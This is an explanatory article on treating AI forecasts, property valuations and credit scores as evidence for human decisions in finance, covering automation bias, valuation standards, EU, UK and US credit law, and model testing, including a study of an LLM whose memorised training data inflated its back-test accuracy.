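# Using AI forecasts, valuations and credit scores as inputs to professional judgement in finance

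## What AI produces in finance and why it gets treated as a conclusion

Decision support means using a computer's output as one piece of evidence for a decision that a person makes and is responsible for. In finance that output is usually a number, such as a company's earnings next year, the price a building would fetch, or the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Banks, fund managers and valuation firms have used such numbers from statistical models for decades. Many now come from machine learning, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write analysis. "AI output" means the forecast, valuation, score or written analysis that any of these systems produces. The reviewer is the analyst, valuer, loan officer or manager who decides what to do with it.

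*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of the firms surveyed were already using AI, up from 58% two years earlier. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) adds that 55% of the uses firms reported involved some automated decision-making. Those figures are two years old, and in its 2026 reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England described adoption as moving into credit risk assessment and trading, where an error costs more than in a customer-service chatbot.

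### Forecasts, valuations and scores

A forecast is an estimate of a future figure, such as a company's revenue, its earnings per share or the losses on a loan book. Equity analysts use earnings forecasts to set price targets, portfolio managers use them to decide what to hold, and company treasurers use cash forecasts to decide how much to borrow. The actual figure eventually becomes known, but often after the money has been invested or borrowed.

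A valuation estimates what an asset is worth on a given date. For property, an automated valuation model (AVM) uses recent sales and characteristics such as floor area, age and location. Mortgage lenders use it to decide how much to lend against a home, and valuers use it to check their own figures. For a company, a common method is the discounted cash flow (DCF), which adds up expected future cash flows after reducing each one for time and risk. A cash flow *C* due in *t* years counts as *C* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the yearly discount rate, so £100 due in five years at 10% adds about £62. The sale of a house soon after its valuation is a fair test of the AVM, but a private company may not change hands for years, so its DCF may never be tested in this way.

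Credit and risk scores rate how likely a borrower is to default or a position is to lose money. A credit score is usually based on a probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a stated period. The classic model, logistic regression, multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results into a sum *z*, and converts that sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). A sum of −3 gives about 4.7%. Loan officers use the score to approve, price or refer an application, and risk managers use it to set aside money for losses. A single loan can't show whether 4.7% was right, because the borrower either repays or defaults, so checking the estimate requires a large group of similar loans.

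The systems behind these outputs differ in how much a reviewer can see. A regression has a short list of weights that anyone can read. Machine-learning models find combinations of facts that no analyst specified in advance, and they are often more accurate than regressions but much harder to follow. An LLM can read a company's filings and write out a forecast with reasons. An agent is an LLM that also uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as fetching the filings, building the spreadsheet and drafting the memo. In July, Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) reported that large US banks had begun to give agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) described the two companies as competing for the work that junior bankers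 do at night.

A regression produces a number, and someone then has to write the paragraph explaining it and decide how confident to sound. An AI agent can deliver the number, the spreadsheet and the finished paragraph together, so the first version a reviewer reads may already look like a conclusion.

### How an estimate becomes a conclusion

Most of these systems report a point estimate, which is a single figure for an uncertain quantity. Suppose a lender is considering a loan of £2.8 million against a small office building. The lender's valuation model puts the building at £4.0 million, and the screen shows only that figure. According to the supplier's technical document, 80% of comparable buildings sold within 15% of the model's figure, which here means between £3.4 million and £4.6 million.

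An analyst enters the model's £4.0 million property valuation into a spreadsheet, which returns a loan-to-value ratio of 70%, against the lender's limit of 75%. The analyst writes in the credit memo that "the property is worth £4.0 million and the loan is within policy". The committee compares 70 with 75 and approves the loan. But the loan breaches the limit if the property is worth less than about £3.73 million, which is less than 7% below the estimate and well within the model's usual error. If the property is worth £3.4 million, the ratio is 82%.

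Nobody in this chain did anything unusual. The supplier published the error range, the analyst copied the figure correctly, and the committee applied its own rule. But nobody decided that the building was worth £4.0 million. The model's estimate appeared in the memo as a fact, and the committee took it for the analyst's professional view.

The UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software and not AI, shows the harm that can follow when people treat a system's output as a conclusion. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in about 14,000 branches, where it reported shortfalls in the accounts without offering a way to explain them. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* recounts that the Post Office relied on Horizon's miscalculations, despite contrary evidence and internal warnings, and wrongly prosecuted more than 700 branch operators.

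### Deferring to a wrong figure

Psychologists call the central error here automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking or missing what the machine failed to flag. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines two forms. An error of commission is a wrong action taken on wrong advice, as when a loan officer approves an application because of a faulty score. An error of omission is a failure to act because no alert came, as when a portfolio manager doesn't read a borrower's latest accounts because the monitoring system raised no warning. Omissions are harder to catch in a file review because they leave no disputed figure.

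Anchoring is a related effect, in which a figure someone has already seen pulls their own later estimate towards it. It can affect even a reviewer who checks the model's output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a valuer who inspected the office building and found a failing roof would have valued it at £3.5 million. Having first seen the model's figure of £4.0 million, the same valuer starts from there, deducts something for the roof and settles on £3.8 million.

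Researchers can measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person abandoned a correct first judgement for the system's wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces this measure to an earlier review of the field. The count requires a record of the first judgement, which an ordinary credit file might not contain.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Romeo and Conti report that people trust a system more than they should when its output is laborious to verify, and that mental overload makes this worse. They also report that a more accurate system earns more trust and so receives less scrutiny. For example, a reviewer who has seen two hundred sound valuations has little reason to examine the next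 one. The evidence on time pressure is less settled, and *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that its effect may depend on the task.

Small features of an interface can also affect whether people correct AI errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task using suggestions marked as AI-generated, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. A lending system creates the same imbalance if accepting a score takes one click but departing from it requires a written form. Romeo and Conti found that adding explanations to the output, a popular remedy, often makes a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust.

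People's attitudes to AI also affect how they use its output. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them synthetic, with guidance that was correct only half the time. Among participants who believed the guidance came from AI, those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans had no such effect among those who believed the guidance came from people.

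The evidence is thinnest for accountability. Bengio and colleagues list greater personal accountability for decisions among the remedies that researchers have proposed, mostly from work on older kinds of automation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides indirect support. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is somewhat reassuring for finance, where reviewers know their field and answer for losses. The reassurance does not extend to a reviewer with forty files to clear by Friday, because a heavy workload can make the bias worse.

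### Rejecting a right one

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. As *Human aversion?* (2025) summarises it, people punish an algorithm for a mistake they would forgive in a human. An analyst shows this aversion when they remember the one quarter in which the earnings model missed badly but forget a colleague's similar misses.

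Both errors can appear in the same group of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier AI-advised rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public (3.9% of trials against 9.0%), but the two groups failed to follow correct advice at about the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). The second pair of figures probably overstates distrust, because the experiment could not distinguish participants who doubted the AI from those who felt sure of their first answer. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

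Reviews of the wider research find that attitudes to AI vary. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools two decades of experiments on 76,142 consumers and finds a slight average aversion to AI that depends heavily on context. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales met both conditions. By that logic, professionals should be too ready to accept an AI earnings forecast, and a loan officer may be too reluctant to accept an AI credit score for a family business whose owner they know. Aversion is often stronger among domain experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

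People often follow AI advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own. The two recommendations came from different 2024 models given identical product information. 81% of participants made changes, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the suggested distance. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Including a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

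The savers who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with more risk and more expected return, but no detectable gain in return per unit of risk. The advice they saw was assigned at random, so chance partly determined how much risk they took. These savers were not professionals, but settling on a figure between two estimates is common in valuation too. This is sound only if the weights reflect how accurate each estimate is.

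### The record of statistical rules against experts

The suspicion that experts might do better not to override a formula long predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did about as well or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that the rule almost always did as well or better.

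Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that rules were on average about 10% more accurate than experts, a modest margin. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were roughly equal, which still favours the rule wherever it is cheaper. Experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. Their weakness seems to lie more in combining evidence than in gathering it, because people, unlike a formula, weight the same fact differently from one day to the next.

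These studies concerned human health and behaviour. The finding probably carries over best to consumer credit, where a lender sees thousands of similar borrowers and learns within a few years who repaid. It is a weaker guide to valuing a single company, where there may be no comparable cases and no early way to check the estimate.

Meehl compared people with rules, but in decision support the two work together, with mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

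In one experiment in their collection, for example, AI alone was right about which hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so cases like the hotel reviews, where adding a person lowers accuracy, have probably become more common. Direct evidence from finance professionals is scarcer, but it includes experiments with loan officers. *The upside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) also describes a study of analysts after the data provider FactSet added generative AI in 2023.

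Medicine offers a counter-example. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic cases, in which groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone. It attributes this to people and machines making different mistakes, which partly cancel out. That benefit depends on the human judgement being independent. A valuer who has already anchored on the model's £4.0 million will tend to repeat the model's mistake, so much less of the error will cancel out.

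## Settling who owns the conclusion

Before anyone uses an AI output, the firm has to decide whether the output will inform a decision or in effect make it, and who will answer for the result. This is harder to settle later, because once a score or valuation is part of a live process, staff build their deadlines around it, and a reviewer who was meant to weigh it may not have the time or information to do so.

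Either role can be legitimate. A bank may sensibly let a model approve small overdrafts without human review, and the evidence that people can make a good model's results worse is a reason to consider it. A problem arises when the firm's paperwork describes a human decision that isn't part of the actual process.

### Testing the reviewer's role

To test who owns a conclusion, a firm can ask whether the decision would change without the reviewer. In the invented office loan example, if software had filled in the credit memo instead of the analyst, the committee would have seen the same loan-to-value ratio and approved the same loan. The model's output therefore determined the building's valuation, although the memo carried the analyst's name.

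For a process that is already running, the firm can apply the test to its records. It compares each final decision with the one that the output and the written policy would have produced alone, and counts the differences. A small sample can mislead, because even when a check of *n* cases finds no differences, the true rate of differences could be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is about 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300.

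A good model and a good valuer will agree most of the time, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the reviewer is idle. The reviewer may have inspected the building and confirmed the model's figure. The firm therefore also needs to ask what the reviewer could find that would change the outcome, and it can ask this before the first case arrives. For the office building, the answer might be a failing roof, a lease about to expire or a recent sale that the model missed. The reviewer then needs access to that information, time to look at it and authority to act on it. If nobody can name such a finding, or the reviewer would never see it, the model's output determines the outcome.

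The test shows who decides, but not whether the decisions are good. A reviewer who changed one file in five at random would pass it. US bank guidance SR 26-2 addresses the separate question of whether relying on the model is justified.

More than one person may be responsible for a lending decision. The people who chose the lender's 75% limit and valuation model answer for the policy, while the person who applies it to a particular borrower answers for that case. In a fully automated process, nobody applies the policy to individual borrowers, so the firm should name whoever sets the policy as the owner of the results.

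A similar rule applies to published forecasts. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation AC requires research analysts to certify that the views in their reports accurately reflect their personal views. An analyst can examine a model's earnings forecast and adopt it as their own, but has no personal view to certify if they only pasted it into the report.

### What makes a figure a professional valuation

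The rules on who owns the conclusion are clearest in valuation. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, publishes the Red Book, the standards its members follow for written valuations. RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) quotes the current edition's rule that the output of an automated valuation model does not comply if no valuer has applied professional judgement to it. The rule applies however accurate the output is, and a surveyor's valuation may well comply even if it turns out to be 10% wrong.

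The rule also works in the other direction. Once a member has applied judgement to an AVM-derived figure, RICS treats supplying that figure as providing a written valuation. The Red Book therefore warns valuers to consider the implications of both accepting an AVM output and adjusting one by hand. Suppose a lender emails a surveyor the model's figure of £4.0 million for a quick opinion, and the surveyor replies that £3.8 million looks closer. The surveyor, who may never have visited the building, has arguably just provided a written valuation, with the duties that go with it.

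The Red Book rightly deals with this point under terms of engagement, since the client and the surveyor should agree at the start whether the client is buying a model's output or a valuer's conclusion. A separate RICS standard on members' use of AI adds duties to keep records and inform clients.

The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) writes the International Valuation Standards (IVS), which cover a wider range of assets, including private companies and financial instruments. The standards bind a valuer only where a law, a professional body or a contract requires them. The current edition took effect on 31 January 2025. IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026) quotes the council's rule that no model, for example an automated valuation model (AVM), can produce a compliant valuation without a valuer applying professional judgement. IVSC's *Navigating the Rise of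 AI in Valuation* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, which can support valuers but cannot replace their judgement and scepticism.

In IVSC's draft of the next edition, *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft*, a valuation model "converts inputs into outputs used in the development of a value". A value is the valuer's own quantitative conclusion, and a valuer is an individual or group with the necessary qualifications and experience. By these definitions, the model's £4.0 million is an output, and it can contribute to a value only when a qualified person reaches a conclusion.

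The council also revised its definitions of professional judgement and professional scepticism. IVSC says it wanted to make clear that AI cannot exercise either "at this point in time", and that both need a valuer's input. With that wording, the council could change its view in a later edition as the tools improve.

### Opaque tools and ranges in the 2028 draft

The IVSC consulted on the draft from 30 January to 30 April 2026. It plans to publish the final text on 31 January 2027 and bring it into effect a year later, although valuers may adopt it early. The draft is not yet binding, and its wording may change.

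Most of the new material on AI concerns tools with "opaque or non-transparent logic", meaning the valuer cannot readily explain or verify how they reached a result. The draft allows valuers to use such tools under certain conditions. The valuer and the client would have to record any significant proposed use in the scope of work, the document that sets the terms of the job. The valuer would then have to run quality controls on the model before issuing the report, keep a record of them and disclose the significant use of AI in the report.

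The valuer would remain responsible for the figure, whoever supplied the model. A valuer without a suitable model could get one from an outside supplier, but would first have to assess and document what the supplier can do. The supplier's reputation would count as evidence in that assessment.

IVSC's draft would require the valuer to "understand the way the valuation model operates", which nobody can fully do with a tool whose reasoning cannot be explained. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which lets valuers use a model that lacks some desirable characteristics, including transparency, if they conclude that it is appropriate for the job. The duty to understand the model has no such exception. The most workable reading is that a valuer must know what inputs the tool uses, what it was built to estimate and where it tends to fail, but need not be able to trace every figure.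 The final text should clarify this, because a strict reading would rule out many of the tools that the other paragraphs permit.

The draft would also require the scope of work to state whether the valuer will give a point estimate, a range, or a point estimate within a range. A valuer who gives a range would have to disclose its purpose, how they derived its boundaries and how they chose any point estimate within it. If the valuer gave a range of £3.4 million to £4.6 million for the office building, they would have to explain in the report that it comes from the supplier's finding that 80% of comparable buildings sold within 15% of the model's figure.

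This may help business valuation more than mortgage lending. The IVSC says many valuations of businesses and financial instruments already report a range, but rules for secured lending often prohibit one. A bank may therefore still get a single figure for a building, and its analyst will have to find the likely error separately.

### The American rule on appraisal technology

US appraisers work under the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), which the Appraisal Standards Board writes. On 16 April 2026, the board adopted Advisory Opinion 41 (AO-41), on the use of technology in appraisals and appraisal reviews. According to the announcement, reprinted in Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026), the opinion is already available and will appear in a future edition of the USPAP guidance manual. The announcement gives no separate effective date. An advisory opinion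 explains how existing standards apply and doesn't create new ones, so appraisers already had the underlying duties.

AO-41 covers AVMs, regression software and generative AI, and applies to land, buildings, personal property and intangible property. The board consulted on two drafts. Under the first, as summarised by TALCB, the Texas appraisal regulator, a tool's output was not an appraisal conclusion, and appraisers remained accountable when they relied on a tool. Under that draft, an appraiser who relied on outputs or terms they did not understand might breach USPAP's competency rule. NAR (2026), the US association of realtors, commented that the guidance appeared generally helpful for interpreting USPAP.

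The second draft is clearer about how well an appraiser has to understand a tool. NAA (2026), the newsletter of the National Association of Appraisers, reports that the board made competency a functional standard, not an engineering one, so an appraiser need not reverse-engineer the tool. The IVS draft still lacks this distinction.

Hogan writes in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* that, under the adopted opinion, appraisers must understand a tool's method well enough to know whether its results are credible, and must treat those results as inputs to their own conclusion. The opinion also replaces advisory opinions AO-18 and AO-37. Hogan is chief appraiser at a company with an interest in valuation technology, and so has a reason to present the opinion as welcoming to that technology. But Hogan's account of who is responsible matches the drafts.

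The Red Book, the IVS and USPAP govern figures presented as professional valuations. They don't stop a lender from using an AVM figure on its own if its regulator allows it. The lender then owns the decision to rely on the model, and its files should describe the figure accurately. The analyst's memo on the office building could have said "the supplier's model estimates £4.0 million, and no valuer has reviewed this figure". The committee would then have known that nobody had yet judged what the building was worth.

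### A lender with a cut-off of 600

The rules on credit start from the position of the borrower, who may never learn that a model was involved. An example, again with invented numbers, illustrates their effect. A lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans each month and buys a credit score for each applicant from an agency. Its policy is to refuse everyone who scores below 600. For each of the 380 applicants below that line, a loan officer sees a name, a score and the recommendation "refuse", and clicks "confirm" after about six seconds. Last month the officer confirmed all 380 refusals.

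One of those applicants scored 585 because the agency still listed a debt the applicant had repaid. Nothing on the officer's screen could have revealed the mistake. Without the officer, the lender would have refused the same 380 people, so the score and the cut-off determined the decisions.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express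 their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies.

The lender cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a loan officer confirm every refusal. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data. An officer who sees only a score and a button does not meet these requirements.

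### When the score itself is the decision

The agency argues instead that it only supplies a number and the lender decides what to do with it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument before the EU's Court of Justice in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

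In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's reading of Article 22, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's final step counted, the agency would escape Article 22 and the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

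The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it. A lender that refuses 70% of low scorers after properly reviewing each file could argue that it is not doing so. A lender that refuses all 380 could not, so the agency's score of 585 counts as a decision and needs one of the exceptions to be lawful. The contract exception fits poorly because the applicant wants a contract with the lender, not the agency. That leaves explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. An agency therefore has good reason to ask its clients how they use its scores, because a client's one-click process can put the agency in breach.

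The lender's own refusal is also open to challenge, because the officer who clicked to confirm it exercised no judgement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that firms could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but the officer's click would still not count as a human decision.

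The Court's later ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025) concerns what the applicant can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome could be sufficient.

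That kind of explanation would help the applicant who scored 585. If the agency wrote "without the unpaid debt on your file, your score would have been 640", the applicant would see at once that the file was wrong. A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's.

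The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers rights when automation is only part of the process. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation and a review of the decision. The consumer does not have to show that the officer's involvement was a formality.

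### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

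The officer with the "confirm" button could do almost none of this, because the screen gave no way to interpret the score or reverse the recommendation. Adding a "disagree" button would fix only part of the problem, since there is evidence that oversight that exists mainly on paper often fails.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The lender has about a year before Article 14 applies to its system. The delay does not affect the GDPR, under which the one-click process is already a problem.

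### British and American lenders

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which includes credit scoring. A firm would find it very hard to describe the officer's six seconds as meaningful involvement.

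But the consequences are milder than in the EU. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, a lender with a lawful basis for using the data may automate as long as it provides safeguards. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. A UK lender that provides these safeguards gains very little by having a person merely click to approve each decision.

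US federal law gives credit applicants no general right to have a person make the decision, but it does entitle them to reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason under the regulation. If the lender's officer knows only that the applicant scored 585 and the minimum is 600, the lender needs more specific reasons to give the applicant.

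Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must relate to the factors actually scored, if it used a scoring system, or the factors actually reviewed, if a person made the judgement. Because the officer reviewed only the score, the lender has to get its reasons from the scoring model. If the model's supplier can't provide them, the lender can't use the model to refuse credit without breaking the rule.

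The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when a lender relies on an agency's score. The lender must disclose the score, the key factors that lowered it and the agency that supplied the credit report. It must also tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. An American applicant who scored 585 because of a repaid debt would have a good chance of finding the mistake, but only after being refused.

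### Choosing between automation and a real review

The lender can fix its process by openly automating the decision. It would remove the click and name its head of credit policy as the owner of the 600 cut-off and its results. In the EU, it would also need to establish with the agency which Article 22 exception each relies on. Applicants would receive a proper explanation, and those who contested a refusal would reach someone who could review the file and reverse the decision. This suits a lender whose score is accurate and whose officers have nothing to add to it.

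Alternatively, the lender can let officers decide the cases where they are most likely to have information the score doesn't reflect. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants score between 560 and 640. An officer could spend 15 minutes on each, with the full credit report, recent bank statements and the authority to approve or refuse. This would take about 38 hours a month, compared with the 38 minutes the officer now spends confirming all 380 refusals. The lender would still be automating the refusals below 560, and would have to provide the safeguards for those applicants.

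After three months the officers would have reviewed 450 applications, and the lender could compare their decisions with those the cut-off alone would have made. If they never differed, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 0.7%. The lender would then have good reason to stop paying for the review and to treat those decisions as automated too.

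## Testing the tool before relying on it

Anyone responsible for a conclusion needs to know how large the errors of the tool behind it tend to be on similar cases. They can rarely learn this from a supplier's headline accuracy figure, because the supplier may have measured it on different assets or in a calmer market. If the tool is an LLM, its training data may also have included the outcomes used to test it, which can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

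### The US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators describe how to test a model in SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. According to the cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it should matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

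The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Those consequences can come from decisions based on the output, so an accurate model still carries high risk if a bank misuses it. For example, a valuation model that works well for suburban houses becomes risky when a lender applies it to farms. The amount of testing should reflect the model's complexity and how much depends on its output.

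The regulators also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to have them fixed. An analyst who chose the tool and recommended it to clients is not independent, and a junior validator whom the head of lending can ignore lacks the standing. The quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the firm is organised, so a small firm could use a competent colleague from another team.

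SR 26-2 isn't binding, and a bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a credit score from a logistic regression and most property valuation models, but not an earnings forecast written by an LLM. Its steps are still a sensible way to test an LLM, provided the tester also deals with some problems that older models don't have.

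### Stating the use and choosing a baseline

Under SR 26-2, development begins with a clear statement of purpose, and a firm buying a tool needs one too. Suppose an asset manager is considering an LLM tool that reads company filings and forecasts revenue. The firm could state the purpose as "Forecast next quarter's revenue for 100 industrial companies, one month before they report, as one input to the analyst's own forecast." It would then know which cases to collect and what counts as an error, which it couldn't learn from a purpose as vague as "help with research".

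The manager also has to choose a measure of error before seeing any results, because the ranking of two tools can depend on the measure. The manager chooses the average percentage gap between forecast and reported revenue, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. This measure would work badly for earnings, which can be so close to zero that a small miss becomes a very large percentage.

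An error figure means little without a baseline, a simple method the tool has to beat. For revenue, the baseline could be revenue from the same quarter last year, adjusted for recent growth. Where analysts' forecasts exist, their average is a second and usually tougher baseline.

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a model's error can be without a baseline. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model without internet access, to estimate US inflation for the current month. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, was 0.217 for January 2019 to April 2023 and 0.080 for May 2024 to June 2025. Inflation was much steadier in the second period, so the lower error doesn't show that the model improved. The error of the Cleveland Fed's published estimates fell from 0.098 to 0.011, so GPT-4 Turbo's error went from 2.2 times as large as the Cleveland Fed's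 to 7.3 times as large.

### Back-testing on cases the model has not seen

A back-test compares a model's past or simulated estimates with what happened. The test cases must be ones the developer did not use to build the model, because a flexible model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Ideally, they also come from a later period. A property model built on sales up to 2024 should be tested on sales from 2025, since a random sample of the earlier sales would not show how well it performs when the market changes direction. The inputs must also be the ones available at the time, such as a company's accounts as first published rather than as later corrected.

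A back-test of a credit model compares predicted and actual defaults across a large group of loans. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 4.7% chance of default, the lender should expect about 47 defaults. If the borrowers defaulted independently, the count would usually fall between 34 and 60, so 75 defaults would suggest that the model understates risk. Real counts vary more than this because many borrowers get into trouble together in a recession. A test covering only good years therefore provides little evidence of how the model will perform in a recession.

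Banks should apply the same principles to a bought-in model, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret. In the earlier office example, the supplier told the lender that 80% of comparable buildings sold within 15% of the model's figure. Suppose the lender collects 50 recent sales of the kind of building it lends against, none of which the supplier used. If the claim holds for these buildings, about 40 should fall within 15%, but the lender finds only 31. If the true rate were 80%, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time, so the lender should not rely on the supplier's figure for its own loans.

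### Answers already in the training data

An LLM's training data end at a knowledge cut-off date. If a tester asks a model with a 2025 cut-off to forecast a company's 2023 revenue, the training data may include the reported figure, even if the tester supplies only filings from 2022. Look-ahead bias is the inflation of a test result because the model has information from after the forecast date. In older models, it usually came from a mistake in assembling the data, which a careful tester could find and remove, whereas in an LLM the later information is in the model itself.

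In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much economic and market data GPT-4o had memorised. They gave the model, whose training data ended in October 2023, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. Because the model had no other data to forecast from, an accurate answer had to come from memory. For dates before the cut-off, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for GDP growth. After the cut-off, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95. The model could also give the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on some past dates. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods.

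Telling a model to ignore later information may not stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and to predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, which it does about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. There were only a handful of those quarters, so the 40% is imprecise, but a forecaster that was truly about 98% accurate would hardly ever do so badly.

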